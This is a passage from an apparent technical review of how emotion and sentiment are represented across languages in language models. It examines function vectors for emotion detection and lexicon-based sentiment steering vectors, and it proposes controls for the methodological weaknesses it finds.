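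Emotion words are also harder to match between languages than words for objects. Wendler and colleagues cite psycholinguistic evidence that the same concept can carry different emotional values in different languages, and they suggest testing this in future work. The language-specific components of a model's representations may therefore be larger for emotions than for objects such as flowers, and a representation space that leans toward English could distort emotions more.

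The two emotion studies that compared several source languages did not find that English stood out from the others. One examined neurons in speech models, and the other used valence axes from nine stories.

A direct test could use sadness vectors from equal numbers of native texts in English, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Researchers would estimate each vector twice, from different texts, and adjust the number of texts until the vectors were equally reliable in every language. They would then steer text in a fifth language, such as Bengali, with each vector, with the average of the non-English vectors, and with random vectors. If the English vector still worked best in Llama, they could repeat the experiment in Baichuan-2 with Chinese as an additional source. If the Chinese vector worked best there, the two results would mean that the emotion space is centred on the main training language.

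## Moving an emotion-recognition task between languages

A vector can also make a model perform a task, such as translating a word or naming the emotion in a text. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took vectors for emotion recognition from prompts in one language and added them while a model read text in another. The vectors worked almost as well across languages as within one. However, they used a single vector for all the emotions, and the instructions and emotion labels were apparently in English. The result is good evidence that languages share a representation of the task, but not that they share a representation of anger or joy.

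### How to make a function vector

If a prompt contains worked examples such as "hot: cold, big: small", a language model can infer the task and give the opposite of the next word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry much of the information about the task. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The method has six steps:

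1. Run the model on prompts with correct worked examples, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. While the model reads a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.
4. Keep the heads with the highest scores.
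5. Add up these heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector, v.
6. Add v to the hidden state of the last token while the model reads a prompt without examples, giving h + v.

On six simple tasks, this raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy without examples from 8% to 84%, counting only items the model got right with examples. In the smaller GPT-J, the vector for classifying film reviews as positive or negative had little effect.

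Xue and colleagues changed the method in two ways. First, they selected the heads using an unrelated task, in which the model picks out a word of a given type from a list of five. They then averaged those heads' outputs over emotion prompts with five worked examples, separately for each language. Second, they added the vector at several layers, because results were weaker when the selected heads covered only one or two layers. They used 20 heads in Qwen3-8B and five in Llama 3.1 8B.

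### Results with ordinary prompts

The test texts come from the SemEval emotion competition described earlier. The table gives macro-F1 for Qwen3-8B with an instruction, a list of emotions and no worked examples:

| Vector from | English text | German text | Chinese text | Spanish text | Russian text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| English | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
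| German | 50.5 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 60.3 | 70.7 |
| Chinese | 51.5 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| Spanish | 54.4 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 62.8 | 72.4 |
| Russian | 52.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 62.3 | 74.5 |

The five same-language scores average 55.3, and the 20 cross-language scores average 54.3. The average without a vector is 33.1, so a vector from another language provides about 96% of the gain from a same-language vector. The comparison is balanced because each language counts equally as a source and as a target in both averages. Only Spanish and Russian texts scored highest with a vector from their own language.

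English has no special advantage as a source. On English text, the Spanish vector worked better than the English one, and in Llama the English vector gave the lowest score of all five.

### Prompts with distracting labels

The second test used prompts that list colors and nations as well as emotions. The printed example has no instruction, so it doesn't specify which list to use. For the sentence "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No'", Qwen answered "yellow" without a vector and "fear" with one.

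The next table averages the results over the five languages:

| Model and prompt | No vector | Same-language vector | Other-language vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 33.1 | 55.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, distracting | 2.2 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 24.1 | 40.2 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distracting | 20.0 | 45.6 | 44.5 |

Xue and colleagues take the recovery from 2.2 to nearly 50 as evidence that the vectors carry the task independently of the instructions. That seems right, though the score of 2.2 doesn't mean that Qwen couldn't recognize the emotions, because it had no way of knowing that the question was about emotion. The vector supplied that information. The heads are well suited to supplying it because they came from a task that also involves choosing the right kind of word from a list.

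Llama's scores depended heavily on the form of the prompt. With a vector, it did better on the distracting prompts than on the ordinary ones. Even without a vector, it scored 35.5 on Russian text with distracting labels and 21.9 with ordinary prompts. Its ability to recognize emotion in Russian text can't have changed between the two, so much of the variation must come from how it responds to the prompt.

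### Adding vectors to worked examples

Xue and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B five worked examples and added a vector from the same language as the examples. A cell-by-cell comparison of their tables shows that scores rose in 21 of 25 language combinations and fell by up to 1.7 points in the other four, although they describe the improvement as consistent. The average gain was 2.6 points, and the largest was on German text with English examples, where the score rose from 45.2 to 59.1.

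On Russian text, Spanish examples alone scored 77.4, and adding a Spanish vector raised the score by only one point, to 78.4. The paper highlights that 78.4 beats the 73.9 from Russian examples without a vector, but most of that gain came from using Spanish examples.

The language of the examples mattered far more than the language of the vector. Without vectors, the average was 66.1 with examples in the same language as the text and 57.7 with examples in another language, a gap of about eight points, compared with one point for vectors used alone. Examples can show how annotators in one language use the labels, such as how often they mark two emotions in the same text. A function vector seems to lose most of this information, which would make it easier to transfer between languages but less accurate. But part of the contrast may come from the scoring. With examples, the model could write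 up to ten tokens, but without them the researchers scored only the first token, so the model could name at most one emotion.

### One vector for every emotion

The researchers add the same vector to an angry text and a joyful one, so the vector can't indicate which emotion a text expresses. The model has to identify the emotion from the text itself.

Averaging explains why so little about individual emotions would survive. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that a function vector from several worked examples is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples, with an average cosine of at least 0.925 in Gemma 2 2B. They studied simpler tasks, but suppose the same holds for emotion, and each example contributes t + e, where t is the part common to all examples and e the part specific to its emotion. The average is then

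v = t + (average of e over the examples)

The second term is a fixed blend of anger, joy and the other emotions. It might make the model more sensitive to emotion in general, or favour emotions that are common in the examples, but it can't distinguish an angry German text from a joyful one. Even if the model recognized anger through entirely separate representations in German and English, the English vector could still make it report the emotion it had recognized in the German text.

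Function vectors also transfer between languages for tasks unrelated to emotion. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from prompts that translate English words into French, German or Spanish. Each vector raised the rank of correct translations in other languages, including Hindi and Arabic, among the model's predictions. Removing the vector's direction made translation worse but changed accuracy on other benchmarks by at most one or two points. Xue and colleagues report no such test of whether their vectors are specific to emotion.

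### English instructions and English labels

In the German prompts that the paper prints, the instruction, the emotion labels and the word "Answer" are all in English, and only the text to classify is in German. The other languages probably used the same template. If so, a "Russian" vector comes from Russian texts paired with English words such as "anger" and "joy".

Todd and colleagues found that the strongest function-vector heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the worked examples. If the heads in Qwen do the same, they attend to much the same English words whether the texts are in Russian or English. The vectors could then be nearly identical even if the model represents the texts in the two languages differently.

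The vectors are very similar across languages, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama. Xue and colleagues see this as support for a shared representation of the task. But *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B between function vectors from prompts with the same question format, even for tasks as different as finding an antonym and forming a plural. Vectors for the same task were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. High similarity may therefore reflect the shared template more than the shared task.

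Opiełka and colleagues also found that function vectors can encode the language of the answers. When they steered the 70B model towards the opposite of "salty", a vector from English examples strongly promoted "sweet", while one from French examples promoted the beginnings of French words. Using English labels for every language avoids this problem. If German texts had German labels, a vector from English examples might push the model towards "anger" instead of "Wut", which could widen the one-point gap between same-language and cross-language vectors.

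### Naming an emotion and naming the right one

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) distinguish recognizing which labels are possible in a classification task from matching a text to the right one. They measured recognition by the share of answers that belong to the label set. In Llama 3 8B, across seven datasets, removing the attention heads most important for recognition cut this share from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the heads most important for matching lowered accuracy by about 30 points, but lowered the share by only about 10.

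They attribute poor performance without worked examples mainly to a failure to recognize the labels, and vectors from the label-recognition heads largely corrected that failure. These heads were also much more similar across tasks than the matching heads. Heads chosen on a word-list task, like those of Xue and colleagues, are therefore more likely to help a model recognize the labels than to help it tell fear from sadness.

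A change in label recognition alone could produce the jump in German from 16.9 to 44.1. Suppose a model's first token always names an emotion, with a precision of 0.5 (half the emotions it names are correct) and a recall of 0.4 (it finds 40% of the emotions present). Its F1 is

2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.44

Now suppose it names an emotion for only a quarter of the texts, and begins its answer to the others with a word such as "The". If it is just as accurate when it does name one, precision stays at 0.5 but recall falls to 0.1:

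2 × 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.17

These figures match the German scores almost exactly, although the model recognizes emotion equally well in both cases. Xue and colleagues don't report how often the first token named an emotion.

Some evidence suggests that the vectors do more than make certain answers more likely. Todd and colleagues built artificial vectors that promoted the same 100 top words as a real function vector, and the one for antonyms reached only 5% accuracy, compared with 48% for the real one. A function vector therefore usually contains more than a list of likely answers. In the tests with worked examples, where the model had already seen the labels in use, adding vectors reduced both missed cases and false alarms for anger and disgust. A tendency to name those emotions more often would have increased the false alarms. False alarms rose for joy, and for fear, sadness and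 surprise the model used the labels less readily. These results are pooled over five languages, so they don't show whether a vector from another language improves the recognition of anger as much as one from the same language.

### Controls that would separate the two readings

The most useful control would be a vector from an unrelated labelling task with the same layout. Researchers could label the same English texts by topic instead of emotion and apply the resulting vector to German emotion prompts. If the topic vector also raised the German score from 17 to about 44, the emotion vector would mainly encode the instruction to answer with one of the listed labels. If the score rose much less, the emotion vector would have to encode something about emotion, though possibly only the instruction to identify it.

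Another vector could come from emotion examples with shuffled answers, which the method already uses to choose heads. It would carry the emotion labels but no correct link between texts and labels. Random vectors of the same length are also necessary. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested them alongside vectors for 12 languages, and the random vectors accounted for 1.4 points of a 4.9-point gain.

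Researchers could also remove the effect of answer format by comparing only the probabilities the model gives to the emotion labels. The most probable label would then count as the answer, even when the unsteered model would have written "The man". If the English vector no longer improved the German results, its earlier benefit would have come only from changing what the model reports.

Even a clear improvement on that measure would not show that the languages share a representation of anger. Testing for one requires a separate vector for each emotion, like those Maheswaran and Desarkar exchanged between datasets. If the representation is shared, an anger vector from English text should make the model more likely to find anger in German text, but not fear or sadness.

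All five languages in the study have plenty of training text, so its results don't extend to languages such as Yoruba or Emakhuwa. Function vectors might raise scores in those languages too, if models encode more about emotion than their answers show. But a vector that triggers the emotion-naming task can't make up for a failure to understand the text.

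## Steering sentiment in eleven languages

A function vector can make a model name emotions, but it can't make the model's writing happier or sadder. To do that, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) built sentiment vectors from lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. They tested the vectors in eleven languages, three of which (Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese) have little training text, and reported the work in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*.

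In Gemma 3 4B, a steering vector built only from English words gave the text the intended sentiment more than half the time in every language. When the text also had to stay in the right language, steering succeeded 95% of the time in English but only 26% in Sundanese. Building the vector from words in all eleven languages hardly narrowed this gap.

### From word lists to a steering vector

The words come from the NRC-VAD lexicon, which rates English words for valence on a scale from 0 to 1 and has translations into many languages. The method has five steps:

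1. Put words rated above 0.8 in a positive list and words rated below 0.2 in a negative list. The English vector uses only English words. The pooled vector uses words from all eleven languages, without duplicates.
2. Run each word through the model and average the hidden states of its tokens, separately at each layer.
3. Subtract the mean for the negative list from the mean for the positive list. This gives the sentiment vector v for that layer.
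4. Choose where to steer. A probe at each layer shows how well that layer separates the two lists, and the researchers steer at all layers, the best half or the best five. Within each layer, a series of decision trees picks out the neurons (here, single numbers in the hidden state) that help to tell the lists apart.
5. While the model writes, add αv to the hidden state of the latest token, but only on the chosen neurons. To make the text more negative, subtract it instead.

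The choice of neurons matters a great deal. When Laurent and colleagues steered all neurons at once, Qwen and Llama often produced gibberish.

The experiment used the base versions of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model continued 1,000 neutral sentences per language, such as "He turned on the computer", once with positive steering and once with negative. GPT-4.1 judged the sentiment of the continuations, and a language identification program checked their language. A continuation counted as a success only if both the sentiment and the language were right.

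### Success rates with English and pooled words

The table gives the percentage of successes:

| Language | Gemma, English | Gemma, pooled | Qwen, English | Qwen, pooled | Llama, English | Llama, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 | 94.3 | 44.5 | 45.1 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| German | 90.7 | 90.5 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 53.4 |
| Chinese | 86.8 | 86.2 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 34.3 | 33.1 |
| Japanese | 80.2 | 76.8 | 23.9 | 23.5 | 20.8 | 18.9 |
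| Indonesian | 82.3 | 82.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 38.6 | 37.0 |
| Icelandic | 62.3 | 66.8 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| Estonian | 78.0 | 77.8 | 19.2 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| Basque | 54.7 | 60.7 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 20.4 |
| Hausa | 54.6 | 58.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Javanese | 37.8 | 37.9 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Sundanese | 25.6 | 27.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

Steering success falls steeply in all three models as training text becomes scarcer. The number of tokens each language's prompts are split into doesn't explain which languages do better. Gemma's tokenizer splits the Icelandic prompts into the most tokens, about 15 on average, compared with 12.5 for the Sundanese ones, yet steering works far better in Icelandic.

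Laurent and colleagues conclude that pooling helps in languages with a medium or small amount of training text. The evidence is good for the medium group (Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque), where the average rose in all three models, although Gemma's gain came entirely from Icelandic and Basque. In the low-resource group, only Gemma's average rose by a statistically significant amount, and Llama's fell slightly.

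Even in Gemma, most of the decline remains after pooling. With the English vector, success averaged 88.2% in the four languages with the most training text and 39.3% in the three with the least, a gap of 48.8 points. The pooled vector narrowed the gap to 45.6 points, but more than a third of that change came from lower scores in the four languages with the most text.

Pooling lowered success most in Chinese text from Qwen, from 53.4% to 48.0%. Laurent and colleagues suggest that Qwen's specialization in Chinese makes it resist "noise" from other languages. But the better vector came from English words, and the pooled list included Chinese ones, so pooling did not dilute a Chinese vector. The pooled vector may instead have steered the text less strongly. It produced the right sentiment less often than the English vector (54.2% compared with 62.0%), but the text stayed in Chinese slightly more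 often (85.8% compared with 82.5%). The same trade-off appeared when Qwen wrote in English.

Laurent and colleagues steered only English with a vector computed from the language's own words alone. They computed such vectors for German, Chinese, Indonesian and Javanese too, but only to compare their lengths and directions. If a Javanese vector changed Javanese text much more than the English and pooled vectors did, that would be direct evidence of a language-specific component.

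### Wrong sentiment or wrong language

A text can fail because it has the wrong sentiment, because it is in the wrong language, or both. The appendix gives separate rates for sentiment and language, from which the share of each kind of failure follows. The next table does this for the pooled vector, in percent of texts:

| Model and language | Both right | Only sentiment right | Only language right | Both wrong |
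|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 94.3 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemma, Basque | 60.7 | 1.2 | 34.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemma, Hausa | 58.9 | 5.5 | 31.2 | 4.4 |
| Gemma, Javanese | 37.9 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 10.7 |
| Gemma, Sundanese | 27.2 | 36.5 | 18.9 | 17.4 |
| Qwen, Hausa | 2.1 | 2.8 | 58.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen, Javanese | 9.8 | 18.8 | 42.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama, Hausa | 9.6 | 6.6 | 66.1 | 17.7 |
| Llama, Javanese | 4.2 | 27.0 | 29.3 | 39.5 |

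In Gemma, 62% to 64% of texts have the right sentiment in each of Basque, Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese. Success is much lower in Javanese and Sundanese than in Basque and Hausa because the text is often in another language. In Qwen and Llama, the sentiment itself is usually wrong.

In all three models, Javanese and Sundanese texts that switched to another language were more likely to have the intended sentiment than those that didn't. In Llama, 41% of the texts that switched out of Javanese had the intended sentiment, compared with 13% of those that stayed in it. The models may have switched to a language that is easier to steer, plausibly Indonesian, which is related to Javanese and Sundanese and has far more training text. However, the researchers don't report which languages these texts were in. The language identification program may also have mistaken some Javanese for Indonesian, and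 the researchers did not check its accuracy on these texts.

### How much sentiment unsteered text already has

Some texts would have the intended sentiment even without steering. The paper shows the sentiment of unsteered text only as bars in a chart, with most texts neutral, but the design of the experiment sets an upper limit. The researchers steer every prompt once towards positive and once towards negative, and an unsteered text can match at most one of the two targets. If p is the share of unsteered texts that are positive and n the share that are negative, they match the target in

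(p + n) / 2

of cases. This can't exceed 50%, and if half the texts are neutral, it is 25%.

Gemma's texts had the right sentiment at least 56% of the time in every language, even with the English vector. English words alone can therefore steer sentiment in all ten other languages, which rules out fully separate representations in this model. The effect is much clearer than the small shifts that "Good" and "Bad" produced in Spanish and Chinese text. In Qwen and Llama, however, the rate was 34% or lower in all three low-resource languages, so some or all of the texts with the right sentiment could have had it without steering.

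Laurent and colleagues also steered random neurons as a control in two low-resource cases, with 100 texts for each condition. In Gemma's Hausa texts, steering the chosen neurons gave the right sentiment 66% of the time, compared with 17% for random neurons in the same layers. In Qwen's Javanese texts, the figures were 27% and 12%. Both differences are statistically significant. But when the text also had to be in Javanese, Qwen succeeded in 9% of cases with the chosen neurons and 6% with random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

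Under steering with the pooled vector, 54% of Gemma's Sundanese continuations were not in Sundanese. The paper doesn't report how often unsteered text stays in the right language. If Gemma also fails to stay in Sundanese about half the time without steering, the vector causes few of these failures.

### Vector length and incoherent output

When the steering is too strong, the text becomes incoherent. One Llama continuation in the Javanese test repeats "Not" and "I" dozens of times. The English vector often made text in other languages incoherent at strengths of 0.75 and above, while text steered with the pooled vector usually stayed more coherent.

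Laurent and colleagues attribute these breakdowns to the length of the vectors. They found that sentiment vectors are longest in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Chinese, and shortest in Javanese. A push sized for English might therefore move a Javanese hidden state far beyond its normal range. For Gemma, they compare the pooled vector, whose length is about 5,000, to a "native Javanese norm" of about 2,000. The second figure is the length of the Javanese sentiment vector, which is the distance between the average positive and the average negative Javanese word, not the length of a Javanese hidden state.

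Suppose a neutral Javanese hidden state lies halfway between these two averages, 1,000 from each. At Gemma's chosen strength of 0.75, the full pooled vector would move it by

0.75 × 5,000 = 3,750

That is nearly four times the distance to the positive average. Scaling the vector to the Javanese length would multiply it by 2,000/5,000, or 0.4, and reduce the movement to 1,500. Lowering α from 0.75 to 0.3 instead would have the same effect. The researchers tested only α values of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and chose one for each model and vector type, not one for each language.

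These figures overstate the size of the intervention, because the researchers added only the part of the vector on the chosen neurons. In Gemma, the length of this part peaks at about 500, so each layer would receive an addition of length at most about 375, or 150 after scaling. The additions can build up across layers, but comparing 5,000 with 2,000 still doesn't describe the intervention. A better comparison would use the length of the Javanese vector on the same neurons and the typical length of Javanese hidden states, but the paper gives neither.

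The separate rates for sentiment and language suggest how much scaling could help. If it kept every text in the right language and left the sentiment results unchanged, Gemma's success rate would rise from 37.9% to 62.7% in Javanese and from 27.2% to 63.7% in Sundanese. English would reach 94.4%, so a gap of about 30 points would remain. In Qwen and Llama, success in Javanese would still be only about 30%. Weaker steering might also change the sentiment less often, though more coherent text could partly make up for this.

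A mismatch between languages can't be the only cause of the breakdowns, because adding the full English vector to Llama at a strength of 0.5, without selecting neurons, also turned English text into gibberish.

### Testing whether pooling helps through length

Laurent and colleagues also ran a test to separate the length of the pooled vector from its direction, using Gemma's Hausa texts. They rescaled the English vector to the length of the pooled one and applied both at the same strength:

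| Vector | Layers and neurons chosen for | Right sentiment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original | English vector | 60.8% | 54.6% |
| English, rescaled | English vector | 61.3% | 56.1% |
| English, rescaled | Pooled vector | 61.4% | 56.5% |
| Pooled | Pooled vector | 64.4% | 58.9% |

Changing the length, strength, layers and neurons accounts for 1.9 of the 4.3 points that pooling added to the success rate. The remaining 2.4 points are not statistically significant, but the corresponding 3-point difference in sentiment is significant (p = 0.037). The direction of the pooled vector therefore seems to help a little in Hausa. The test provides no evidence for or against the proposed mismatch, because the researchers matched the English vector to the pooled one rather than to a Hausa one.

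They suggest that pooling shortens the vector because the languages partly disagree. Their own similarity figures leave little room for this. If every language supplies the same share of both word lists, the pooled vector is an average of eleven separate ones. For n vectors of equal length with a cosine of c between each pair, the average has a length of

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × c)

times the original. With eleven vectors and a cosine of 0.95, this is 0.98, so disagreement would shorten the vector by only 2%. The pooled vector is probably shorter than the English one because it averages long vectors with short ones.

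### Why the full vectors look almost identical

The English and Javanese sentiment vectors had an average cosine across layers of 0.98 in Gemma, 0.97 in Llama and 0.91 in Qwen. Laurent and colleagues see these values as a sign of a "universal" sentiment axis. The values are much higher than the cosines between the valence axes from nine translated stories, but they may have little to do with sentiment.

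Many language models give one or a few tokens a very large hidden state that hardly depends on the text. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that in Qwen3-4B this happens to the first token of the input. From layer 7 on, that token's hidden state has nearly the same length and direction for every input. Laurent and colleagues appear to have run each word through the model by itself. If so, the first token of every word had this nearly constant hidden state from layer 7 on.

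Let M be the hidden state of the first token. In a word with k tokens, M contributes M/k to the average. The sentiment vector then contains

M × (average of 1/k over positive words − average of 1/k over negative words)

This part depends on how many tokens the words have, not on what they mean. Suppose M has a length of 10,000 and 1/k averages 0.6 for positive English words and 0.5 for negative ones. M then adds a component of length 1,000 to the English vector. If the tokenizer splits Javanese words into more pieces, the averages might be 0.42 and 0.40, and the component's length would be only 200. Both components point along M, so the two vectors would point in almost the same direction even if the languages represented sentiment differently. The Javanese vector would also be much shorter, even if the model represented sentiment equally strongly in both languages.

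Two findings fit this explanation. First, Qwen's sentiment vector reaches its full length by layer 6 and then hardly changes. This may be the layer that Shi and colleagues call layer 7, if the two studies count from different starting points. Second, very few neurons seem to hold most of the vector's length. In Gemma, the part of the vector on the selected neurons peaks at about 5% of the full vector's peak length. If the length were spread evenly over Gemma's 2,560 neurons, about six neurons would make up 5% of it, but the selection could keep up to 700, since it used 100 decision trees with at most seven splits each. A few of the neurons it left out therefore probably hold most of the length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that extreme states also have their largest values in only a few neurons.

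The case is less clear for Gemma and Llama. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 4B also has such extreme states, which are larger when the input begins with a special start token. Laurent and colleagues don't say whether they used a start token or included it in the averages.

The cosines are therefore weak evidence about the vectors the researchers added to the models. Cosines on the chosen neurons alone would be more informative, but the study doesn't report them. The neurons chosen for the English and pooled vectors overlapped only partly, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.34 in a middle layer of each model. Laurent and colleagues take this as proof that the two vectors act on distinct pathways, but redundancy and chance could also explain the low overlap, as with the emotion neurons.

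### The length explanation in other studies

Difference vectors are probably shorter in low-resource languages, even without an artifact from the first token. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. They subtracted the model's average hidden state when it plays a character from its average when it answers as its usual self. They averaged only over the words of its answers, which leaves out the first token of the input. Languages with less web text had shorter vectors, even after the researchers divided by the average length of the hidden states in each language.

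The vectors' directions also differed. Their cosines with the English vector averaged 0.85 in languages with plenty of web text and 0.58 in those with little, and the lowest was 0.38, in Swahili. Two separate estimates of the same vector had a cosine of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, so noise explains very little of the difference. The correction used earlier for valence axes would raise the Swahili cosine only to about 0.41. These are persona vectors, but if sentiment vectors behave the same way, rescaling an English vector for Swahili would correct its length but not its direction.

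*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* tested such a correction on math problems, using vectors that shift a model from English towards another language. Each vector taken from another language was rescaled to match the length of the target language's own vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector of the most similar language raised accuracy by 2.6 points, about half as much as the target language's own vector. The vector of the least similar language added only 1.1 points, no better than random vectors, so direction made a clear difference even with length held constant.

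Liu and colleagues gave all their figure-of-speech vectors the same length and strength, yet Bengali text still responded weakly in most of their models. The next table gives the percentage of Bengali texts with the intended figure of speech:

| Model | No steering | Vectors from other languages | Bengali vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
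| Ministral 3 8B | 8.3 | 13.3 | 20.6 |

A push of the same size could still be too large for Bengali if its hidden states cover a smaller range. But size can't be the whole problem, because the Bengali vector was as long as the others and worked better in all four models. Some models may also be poor at writing figuratively in Bengali. When prompted for a particular figure of speech without steering, Qwen3-8B produced it in 21% of texts and Ministral in 61%. A similar test would help with sentiment. If Llama can't write a cheerful Javanese paragraph when prompted with worked examples, a vector probably can't make it do so.

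A steering vector's effect depends partly on its length relative to the model's hidden states. Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, steered models in eleven languages, including Javanese and Sundanese, with vectors that marked a language or the quality of its text. They scaled their language vectors to a standard length. Llama 3.1 models often broke down at the higher strengths they tried, between 1 and 4, while Gemma 2 models remained stable even at 100. The researchers attribute this partly to Gemma's much longer hidden states. Keeping a hidden state's length constant during steering doesn't by itself make the output stable, according to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026). How far the steering vector turns the hidden state also seems to matter.

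### Judging, settings and word lists

Laurent and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's sentiment labels against a human reader's, using 150 texts in English and 150 in Javanese. Averaged over the three labels, GPT-4.1 was right 97% of the time in English and 78% in Javanese. Of the 50 Javanese texts that GPT-4.1 called positive, the reader judged 7 negative and 7 neutral. Of the 50 it called neutral, the reader judged 15 positive or negative. These errors partly cancel out, and they are too small to explain a fall in success from 95% to 38%, but they make differences of one or two points in Javanese meaningless. The check did not cover Hausa or Sundanese. The study also did not measure fluency, so a clumsy but cheerful text counts as a success.

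The researchers chose among the three layer settings separately for each model, language and vector, apparently using the same results that they report. With 2,000 texts, each rate has a standard error of about one point, and choosing the best of three similar results can raise the reported rate by up to another point. This affects both vectors, so it doesn't favour pooling, but gains such as 0.1 points in Javanese or 1.6 in Sundanese could easily come from the choice of setting. The researchers used the same steering strength for every language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found that steering factual answers worked well only when both the layer and the strength were matched to the language, which suggests that using a single strength makes steering less effective.

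All three models are small and have had no instruction training. Larger models may stay in Javanese more reliably, which might make the decline less steep. But size doesn't explain the differences between these three, since Gemma and Qwen have about the same number of parameters.

The non-English word lists are automatic translations of the English one and keep its ratings, so a Javanese word counts as positive if people rated its English source as pleasant. The pooled vector therefore averages eleven versions of an English list, which may make the languages look more alike than lists from native speakers would.

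All eleven test languages also contributed words to the pooled vector, so the study doesn't show how well pooling works for a language outside the pool. The pooled emotion neurons in speech models did carry over to languages that weren't used to select them. An equivalent test here would be to steer Javanese using a vector built from the other ten languages' words, then compare the result with steering that uses words Javanese speakers chose and rated themselves.

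## Whether shared emotion representations follow English-speaking norms

People use emotion words differently in different languages, so an accurate multilingual model's emotion representations should also differ somewhat between languages. Close agreement across languages may reflect meanings that the languages share, or it may mean that the model applies English meanings to every language's emotion words. Research on human speakers indicates roughly how much agreement to expect. Comparisons of models with speakers suggest that models often show too much agreement, but most of these comparisons use the models' answers, which are only indirect evidence about their hidden states.

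### How much emotion words vary between languages

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) compared emotion words in 2,474 spoken languages by looking for cases where a language uses one word for two meanings. This often happens when speakers see the meanings as similar. Persian, for example, has a word that means both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that means both grief and anxiety.

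For each of 20 language families, they linked emotion concepts that share a word and divided the network of 24 concepts into clusters. They then compared the families' clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusters and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colors. The index can be artificially low when a network has few links, so they also averaged it over just the pairs of families that agreed more than chance. Only 57 of the 190 pairs did so for emotions, and their average was 0.22, compared with 0.41 for the qualifying color pairs. Families spoken closer together agreed somewhat more, which suggests that contact and common ancestry shape what emotion words mean.

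The families were much more alike in the broad dimensions that separate their clusters. Valence best predicted the clusters in 13 of the 19 families that could be analysed, and arousal did in the other six. Dominance, certainty, sociality and the urge to approach or avoid added little.

An accurate model could therefore have nearly the same valence direction in every language. But if anxiety had the same neighbors in every language, the model would miss real differences. For instance, anxiety is close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family.

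### Emotion words in encoders from 2023

*Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023) was an early test of whether models impose English meanings. It compared monolingual encoders with the multilingual XLM-R and with an aligned multilingual encoder, which had been trained to give English sentences and their translations similar representations.

The researchers put 271 English emotion words into phrases such as "I feel joy" and machine-translated them into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For each emotion, they listed its distances to the others and correlated this list with the corresponding list from another model or language. This compares how the emotions are arranged, so it works even for models that share no parameters. The table gives the average correlations:

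| Language | Single-language model and XLM-R | With English, in single-language models | With English, inside XLM-R | XLM-R and aligned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.76 | – | – | 0.48 |
| Spanish | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Japanese | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Emotion representations in other languages resemble the English ones much more in XLM-R than in separately trained models. English also keeps its own arrangement of emotions better than the other languages do. The researchers conclude that multilingual training anchors other languages' emotion representations to English.

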